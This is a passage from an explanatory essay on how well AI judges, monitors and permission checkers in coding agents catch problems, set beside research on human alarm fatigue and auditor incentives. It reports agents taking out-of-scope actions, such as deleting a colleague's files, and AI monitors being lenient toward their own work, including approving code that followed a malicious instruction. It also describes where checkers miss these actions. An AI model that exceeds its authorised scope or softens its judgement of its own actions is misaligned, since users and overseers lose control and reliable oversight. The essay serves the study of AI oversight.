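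Extra reasoning helped weak judges but did little for the best ones. A vote among three top judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On 99% of runs, at least one judge gave the right verdict, but there is no way to tell from a vote which judge is right.

### Answers about human rights

The direction of error varied more in a test that required moral and legal judgement. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts labelled the answers, and four models from the same families then judged them. These are the results when the judges had detailed instructions:

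| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Borderline answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 11% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 9% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 7% | 53% |
| Fanar, a Qatari model | 74% | 1% | 91% |

According to Raad and colleagues, every judge except GPT-4o-mini made more misses than false alarms under all three prompts they tried. But by their own counts, Gemini made 189 misses and 224 false alarms under the shortest prompt. Gemini's miss rate was still higher than its false-alarm rate, because about two-thirds of the answers were acceptable.

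The borderline answers had no clearly correct verdict, because experts had labelled them as partly in line with the Declaration. Even with the same instructions, the judges varied widely in how often they passed these answers. Adding four worked examples reduced Fanar's miss rate from 74% to 55% and raised its false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The examples mostly moved its threshold, since *c* fell from 1.5 to 1.0 while *d′* rose only from 1.7 to 1.8.

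Fanar's miss rate also excludes the many answers it never judged. Its safety filter refused to process about 61% of the unacceptable answers and 20% of the acceptable ones. If refusals counted as flags, Fanar would miss 29% of the unacceptable answers and wrongly flag 21% of the acceptable ones. If refusals counted as passes, it would miss 90% of the unacceptable answers. Developers who use such a judge therefore have to decide what happens when it returns no verdict.

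Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The same two people wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and they agreed on 82% of a sample they both checked. When asked whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics, ChatGPT said yes, but with a focus on community safety and trust. The experts labelled this answer unacceptable, so a judge that passed it was counted as missing a violation.

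### Judges and their own work

A judge may also miss problems because it is more lenient toward its own work or that of related models. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own work highly because the work is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by using requirements that a program could check. They took only the requirements that an answer had failed and compared each judge's miss rate on its own answers with its miss rate on answers by unrelated models.

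On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss its own failures as those of other models. The ratio was 6 for the open model gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B, which showed no clear leniency toward itself. GPT-5 didn't necessarily miss many failures. It judged 97% of the requirements correctly overall, and its ratio may be high because it missed very few failures by other models.

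GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group. On a test of following simple instructions, nearly all 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. Combining the votes of judges from five families reduced the leniency but did not remove it.

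*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about 8% of this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were slightly less likely to fail answers from models in their own family, after accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's answers failed. This leniency did not change which models looked safest.

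The counts in *UDHRBench* show no clear leniency by judges toward their own model family. Raad and colleagues report that judges did slightly worse on answers from their own family and suggest that models have trouble detecting their own faults. But with detailed instructions, GPT-4o-mini flagged 208 of ChatGPT's answers, while the experts had found only 126 unacceptable. ChatGPT's answers made up 17% of GPT-4o-mini's flags and about 16 to 17% of the flags by Gemini and Grok, so GPT-4o-mini wasn't noticeably more lenient toward them than the other two judges were.

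A judge's rating can depend more on how the developer presents the work than on who wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a new conversation or right after the model had produced them. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own earlier work. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

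This bias also made models worse at telling good work from bad. In one test of code correctness, the chance that a model rated a working patch above a broken one was 99% in a new conversation, 92% when it rated its own patch in the next turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose most for broken patches. More reasoning did not reliably help. The bias was weaker or absent when the work came from another model or a person, so a test that uses prepared examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be when it checks its own actions.

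### Permission checkers and ambiguous requests

The permission checkers in Claude Code and Codex are separate from the agents whose actions they check, which avoids the conversation format that caused problems in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. But a checker must also work out what the user has authorised, and requests are often vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous software operations tasks. The user's goal was clear, but the request did not specify, for example, which files or services the agent could change.

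The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on actions from its employees' real work. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their own tasks being much more ambiguous. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. This exemption mattered most when the agent had to clean up old files without the expected command-line tool. The agent then often edited the project's records directly, and auto mode let through 93% of out-of-scope actions in these tasks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption in a later version of Claude Code.

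But checking every edit would not have been enough. Among the 160 actions the checker did see, it missed 70% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones, so it was no more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar product from Alibaba. They counted only actions that reached a checker, so unchecked edits don't affect these results:

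| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 15 of 49 (31%) |

For each product, the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance. The checkers had different thresholds, with Codex approving nearly everything and Claude Code blocking about 40% of all actions. But a stricter threshold would have stopped authorised and out-of-scope actions at similar rates, because the checkers could barely tell them apart. The samples are small, so the checkers may have been somewhat better at this than the test could detect. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

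Using a stronger model as the checker did not fix the misses. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

### Rules that nobody had stated

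Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

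Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. A rule might say, for example, that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a certain person and project. Both error rates fell for all three checkers:

| Checker | Misses, before and after | False alarms, before and after | *d′*, before and after |
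|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | −0.2 → 3.4 |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | −0.1 → 2.5–2.7 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | −0.3 → 2.9 |

Misses and false alarms both fell, so the rules improved discrimination between out-of-scope and allowed actions, though Codex's fall in false alarms could be chance. Codex has a range because Yang and colleagues ran its second test on out-of-scope actions twice.

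A checker often needs to know facts about a command's target as well as the rule. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker can't tell whose job it is. Yang and colleagues tested this with ten versions of a common checker. When given the rules, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations if they couldn't see the results of the agent's earlier commands, and 4% if they could. Without the rules, seeing these results did not reduce misses overall.

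Codex's checker still approved some actions that it recognised as unauthorised. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually mentioning that the action was limited or reversible. This may be a sensible policy for preventing serious harm, but it doesn't enforce the user's limits.

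Stating the rules also prevented mistakes before a checker had to catch them. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The study did not test agents that were trying to get round the rules, and stating the rules might not stop them.

### Whether an unstated rule makes a fair miss

It seems unfair to fault a checker for not enforcing a rule it could not have inferred from the information it was given. People also find it hard to decide whether an action is authorised. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether an agent's proposed changes in simulated office tasks were authorised, and they answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings.

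On the other hand, the colleague's files are gone whether or not anyone stated the rule. A user who saw the command might have noticed the problem, and the permission checker replaces that user's approval. The rules were also not impossible to guess. The best of Yang and colleagues' ten common checkers caught 71% of the out-of-scope actions under the original requests, although it also blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

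A checker that can't tell whether an action is authorised can still block it, so that the agent asks the user. About 40% of the actions in this test were out of scope. By the earlier threshold formula, a checker that can't tell which ones should block them all if a miss does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one action in 1,000 were out of scope, a miss would have to do about 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify blocking them all. So whether the checkers were wrong to approve these actions depends on how often ambiguous requests lead to out-of-scope actions in ordinary use, which can't be measured with a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks.

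These approvals should count as misses when judging the safety of the whole system, because unauthorised changes went through, but the results with stated rules are a fairer test of how well a checker recognises violations. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate say which rules the request contained and what the checker could see. *OSReward* has a similar problem, because it has an unusual rule that an agent fails if it answers a question correctly without looking the answer up, but its judges' instructions state the rule.

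### Why the direction doesn't reveal the cause

A tendency to miss problems could come from training that rewards agreement, from penalties for false alarms, or from an expectation that most work is good. These tests can't tell these explanations apart, because the researchers did not control how developers trained the judges.

The differences between models from one developer make any single explanation doubtful. In *OSReward*, GPT-4o was lenient, GPT-5 was nearly balanced, GPT-5.2 was strict and GPT-5.5 was slightly lenient. OpenAI may have changed how it penalised each kind of error, but it also changed much else between these models. The results show that training doesn't always make judges more lenient, but they don't explain why GPT-5.2 was strict.

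Sun and colleagues trained their own judges, partly on failed runs that an earlier version had wrongly accepted. The smaller judge's miss rate fell from 40% to 14%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 13%. Its *c* fell from about 1.0 to zero, and its *d′* did not improve. Training can therefore remove leniency, but the original model could have become lenient for a different reason.

A judge's expectations are another possible cause. A judge that expects problems to be as rare as they were in the student feedback will miss too many in a set like *OSReward*, where more than half the runs failed, even if nobody has penalised it for false alarms. Researchers could test this by giving a judge the same items each time and changing only how common they say problems are. They could then change only how serious they say each type of error is, and see which change moves the judge's threshold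 more.

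## Studies of people who face many alarms

Permission checkers now do a job that users used to do, so it matters how well users did it. Anthropic published the largest test of this in August 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

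The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

Anthropic's figures also show how often the testers and the checker caught the same commands:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
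|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. An inattentive person adds little protection to an automated checker, especially if both tend to catch the same commands.

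Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. Even early in a session, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands or may have expected every prompt to be harmless. Some may also have been used to clicking "approve" in their ordinary work.

The testers also had little reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Each saw only one planted command, and Anthropic didn't vary how many of the other prompts were needless. The decline over a session could therefore come from boredom or a wish to finish, as well as from repeated false alarms. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default.

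Anthropic didn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell from the study how much of their error came from a skewed threshold and how much from poor discrimination. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts in general, their *d′* would be about 0.8 and their *c* about 1.5. This would mean they were both poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to reject anything.

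Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

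### What people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to the August post. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so approving them was usually right. Anthropic suspects many users approve by reflex, because the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

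Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval systems, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Users get much more information when they approve a plan or see the proposed changes to a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command runs whatever code is in the script, so even a fully alert user couldn't judge it without opening the file.

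Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code didn't reliably carry over to actions. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The data are self-reported and don't show how many of the approvals were mistakes.

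People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8. Most of them allowed one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and it is debatable whether that was a mistake. They blocked 68% of the other six.

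These participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because their prompts described each action in plain language, their session was short, and more than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds.

Yan also tested ways to reduce the number of prompts. In one version, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven out-of-bounds actions. This raised the share of prompts that were about out-of-bounds actions from 39% to 70%, but participants blocked 53.9% of those actions, no more than when they were asked about all 18 actions. In another version, participants wrote their own rules for kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds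 actions they were asked about.

Fewer and more precise prompts didn't make people more careful in the experiment. But 18 actions may be too few to cause fatigue, so it can't show what better prompts would do over weeks of work.

### When problems are rare

People miss more problems when problems are rare, even in short sessions. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task resembling airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that rarity mainly shifts the threshold for reporting a target. People become quicker to decide that nothing is there, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

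A higher threshold is partly a sensible response to a low base rate. But in screening baggage or approving commands, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, and people seem to adjust to the base rate without giving enough weight to the difference in harm.

This effect could explain some of the difference between Anthropic's results and Yan's. A tester who saw one dangerous command among 50 prompts faced a base rate of 2%, compared with 39% for Yan's participants. To separate rarity from fatigue, researchers could test rarity by varying the number of dangerous commands in sessions of equal length, and fatigue by varying session length while keeping the share of dangerous commands fixed.

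Planting more problems for people to find might keep them alert. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, reduced misses in the periods that followed, when targets were rare. It is less clear how long this effect would last for someone supervising an AI agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made the available checks fail, while others passed them and were hard to notice.

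The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. But the 11 cases came from just six people, and overall the programmers were no better at finding hidden faults after a visible failure than before one.

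Telling people about their misses may work better. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how well their solutions had worked, and the share of hidden faults the programmers fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Outside an experiment, people seldom get such feedback.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes two responses to a machine that raises alarms. Compliance is the tendency to act on an alarm, and reliance is the tendency to take no precautions while the machine is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, and misses should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less informative.

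Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 30-second trials, and the student had to report this as quickly as possible. Some students had no help, and others had an automated aid that announced these failures. Dixon and colleagues told the students with an aid whether it was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error it made.

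| Aid | Student's *d′* for failures | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.2 | 0.4 seconds |
| Missed 80% of failures, no false alarms | 2.6 | 0.9 seconds |
| Caught every failure, false alarms in 80% of the other trials | 2.0 | 1.9 seconds |

The aid that raised false alarms made students slower and less accurate than having no aid. They eventually acted on 93% of its correct alarms, but apparently checked the gauge first. They also wrongly accepted about a third of its false alarms. Students still complied with alarms from the aid that missed failures, and responded as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

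False alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's distinction doesn't predict. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But during silent periods they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested that explanation by making both errors equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and after each trial they learned whether they had been right.

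Wiczorek and colleagues measured trust as a change in the criterion, *c*, compared with trials without cues:

compliance = *c* without cues − *c* after a red cue

reliance = *c* after a green cue − *c* without cues

Students relied on the green cues when the red cues were right 95% of the time. They showed no such reliance when the red cues were right only 75% of the time, although the green cues were still right 90% of the time. Errors in the green cues had no measurable effect on compliance with the red ones. The same asymmetry appeared even when both kinds of error were equally easy to see. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign that a system is unreliable makes them stop trusting it when it raises no alarm.

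The students would have done better by following the cues. With the less accurate cues, their *d′* was about 1.5 to 1.6, compared with 1.9 for the cues alone. With the more accurate cues, it was at most 2.4, compared with 3.0. Adding a person to an automated check can therefore make decisions worse if the person gives the check too little weight.

### When misses do more harm

These experiments seem to favour overseers that raise few alarms, but the students in Dixon and colleagues' study could make up for the aid's misses by reading the gauge themselves. They reported all but 5% of the failures that the aid missed. If they had relied on the aid alone, 80% of failures would have gone unreported. Someone who reads only the transcripts that a monitor flags has no way to catch the ones it misses.

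The aid also erred so often that students had good reason to watch the gauge. People check less when an aid is usually right. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka call the resulting mistakes automation bias. A person makes an omission error by overlooking a problem the aid didn't flag, and a commission error by following the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In a flight simulation they ran with Mark Burdick in 1999, students without an aid responded to 97% of a set of events. Students with a mostly reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid didn't flag them. They also often followed wrong advice that their other instruments contradicted.

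Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe such over-reliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes in many uses of decision support. Making an overseer more reliable therefore has a drawback. If it misses 10% of dangerous actions rather than 50%, users may check less themselves and let a larger share of its misses through.

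*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) also found that misses can do more harm than false alarms. It tested student pilots with alerts for nearby aircraft and concluded that a system prone to misses hurt performance, while one that made four false alarms for each miss improved it. Laboratory research therefore doesn't support a general rule that false alarms do more harm. Which error is worse depends on how easily people can check an alarm and whether they have another way to notice what the system misses.

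### Hospitals, security teams and air traffic control

Alarm fatigue is best known from hospitals, where monitors sound so often that staff may stop responding to them. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded 2,558,760 alarms from 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. According to a summary of the study, each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms, and 88.8% were false, which is a precision of about 11%.

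These figures measure how many false alarms staff face, but not how many real emergencies they miss as a result. Healthcare Innovation's *UCSF Researchers Log 2.5M Patient Alarms in One Month* attributes many of the alarms to unsuitable settings, patients' conditions and weak algorithms. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the available heart signals, which should reduce false alarms without adding misses. They also suggest sounding an alarm for one common rhythm disorder only when it starts or stops, which would remove repeated alarms about a condition staff already know about.

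Computer security teams have a similar problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in centres that monitor organisations' networks for attacks. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate. The interviews suggest that most of the false alarms were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

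The practitioners in the survey were also less sure about misses than about false alarms. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and only two disagreed. When asked whether the tools often missed attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. False alarms are much easier to notice than misses, which would explain the difference.

People can miss a real alarm among many false ones. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target. A new tool had detected the malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. Target's staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues think distrust of alarms may have contributed, but one case can't show that previous false alarms caused the mistake. They also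 cite an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that security staff did not consider false alarms a major problem.

Security analysts can add to the false alarms. Those who worked for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on doubtful alarms to be safe, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. Takáts's model predicts the same pattern for banks. Passing on doubtful alarms protects the analyst but leaves the customer with more alarms to sort through.

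Air traffic control provides the main evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make people ignore real ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered ones were real. Controllers at those centres also did not respond more slowly.

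Controllers watch the aircraft on radar, so they don't depend on the alert to find out about a conflict. Wickens and colleagues found that they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could also check an alert quickly against what they already knew. A user who sees an unfamiliar shell command has neither advantage.

More than half of these alerts were also real, a far higher share than in intensive care. Other studies found a larger share of unnecessary alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. Wickens and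 colleagues' finding may not apply to systems like that one, where a controller could work for months without a real alert.

### How fatigue affects AI overseers

A model doesn't get tired of raising alarms, and auto mode's steady block rate in Anthropic's study is consistent with this. Human fatigue can still cause a system with an AI overseer to miss more, because people decide whether to keep the overseer on, how to respond to its flags and where to set its threshold.

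Users often disable permission prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

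Turning off approval prompts may do more damage than approving them carelessly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31. These numbers can't show which practice is riskier, because nobody knows how many actions each kind of user allowed without harm.

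A stricter checker can therefore stop fewer dangerous actions overall if its false alarms lead enough people to turn it off. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage of auto mode alone caught about 93% of dangerous actions, and the full checker caught 83% with far fewer false alarms. If everyone kept the full checker on, but more than 11% of users turned off the stricter first stage when it ran alone, the stricter version would stop fewer dangerous actions, assuming those users' work was as risky as everyone else's.

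Fatigue can also affect the people who read a monitor's flags. The monitor in the 1,000-transcript example flags 8 of 10 bad transcripts and 20 harmless ones. If its developer lowered the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 10%, the monitor would flag 9 or 10 of the bad transcripts and about 99 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 29% to 9%. If reviewers recognised 90% of the flagged bad transcripts before the change, they would have to recognise at least 76% afterwards to catch as many.

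Reviewers might still act on most correct alarms despite the false ones. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students whose aid raised false alarms acted on 93% of its correct alarms, compared with 100% for students whose aid never raised false alarms. But more than half of the alarms in that experiment were correct, and reading a transcript takes much longer than checking a gauge. A developer could measure how false alarms affect reviewers by planting bad transcripts among the flagged ones and varying the number of harmless ones.

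Complaints about false alarms can also lead people to raise an overseer's threshold. The security teams that Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed regularly reviewed past alarms with customers and adjusted their rules to remove unwanted ones. Because these reviews don't cover attacks that raised no alarm, they will tend to make the system raise fewer alarms unless someone also tests it with known attacks.

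Fatigue can also affect a checker that learns from users' decisions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat them as lasting preferences. They also describe recent systems that predict a user's permission choices or use developers' feedback to learn when an agent should ask.

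Suppose a developer trained a checker to predict the decisions of Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. An accurate checker would predict a 14% chance of rejection for such a command. If it blocked only the commands that a tester would probably reject, it would let all the dangerous ones through. It would reproduce the habits of tired users, and a test against users' approvals would show hardly any false alarms.

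## How penalties and pay shape auditors, bug hunters and red teams

People may also stay silent about problems because reporting them costs money. An auditor paid by the company under audit can lose the client by finding fault. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many highly polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed this arrangement for about half the factories in the study (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

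### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Hardly anyone checked the auditors' work under the old system, although its rules let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

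The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

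Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. If we treat the engineers' readings as the truth, we can estimate how much the auditors missed:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Auditors' miss rate | At least 65% | At least 14% |

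The miss rates are minimums because they were calculated as if all the auditors' flags were right. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit, and the new rules reduced that share by about 80%. The old reports on soot and dust from boilers were especially implausible. Auditors put 73% of these readings just below the limit and 7% over it, while the engineers found 19% just below it and 59% over it.

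Lack of skill can't explain these results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. But the new rules probably also made auditors better at telling clean plants from dirty ones, not just more honest. The higher fee covered the cost of measuring, and an auditor who never takes a measurement can't tell the two apart.

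The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit.

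The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors could still win business by being lenient if repeat measurements were the only change. The old system also illustrates the earlier calculation about a rater whose employer rarely audits unflagged items. The penalty for a miss was severe, but auditors had little reason to expect to be caught.

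### Who pays AI auditors and who checks them

AI audits resemble Gujarat's old system in that developers often choose their outside testers. Anthropic, for example, commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against attacks, then published the results in its own announcement. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute don't depend on developers for funding, but they usually need a developer's cooperation to examine a model before release. A developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can therefore offer less access next time, even if it doesn't pay the auditor.

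Repeat checks are also rare. A second team seldom audits the same model without knowing what the first team found.

A pollution audit compares a measurement with a legal limit, while two honest AI auditors can disagree about whether a behaviour is dangerous. An AI developer may also want to hear about flaws while it can still fix them, and prefer silence only once the findings are about to become public. The Gujarat results show how much a similar arrangement distorted audits that were far easier to verify, but they don't prove that AI auditors soften their reports.

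The Gujarat reforms could be applied to AI audits. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat one audit in five. AI has few qualified auditors, so random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 firms took part in the first year.

### Penalties for invalid bug reports

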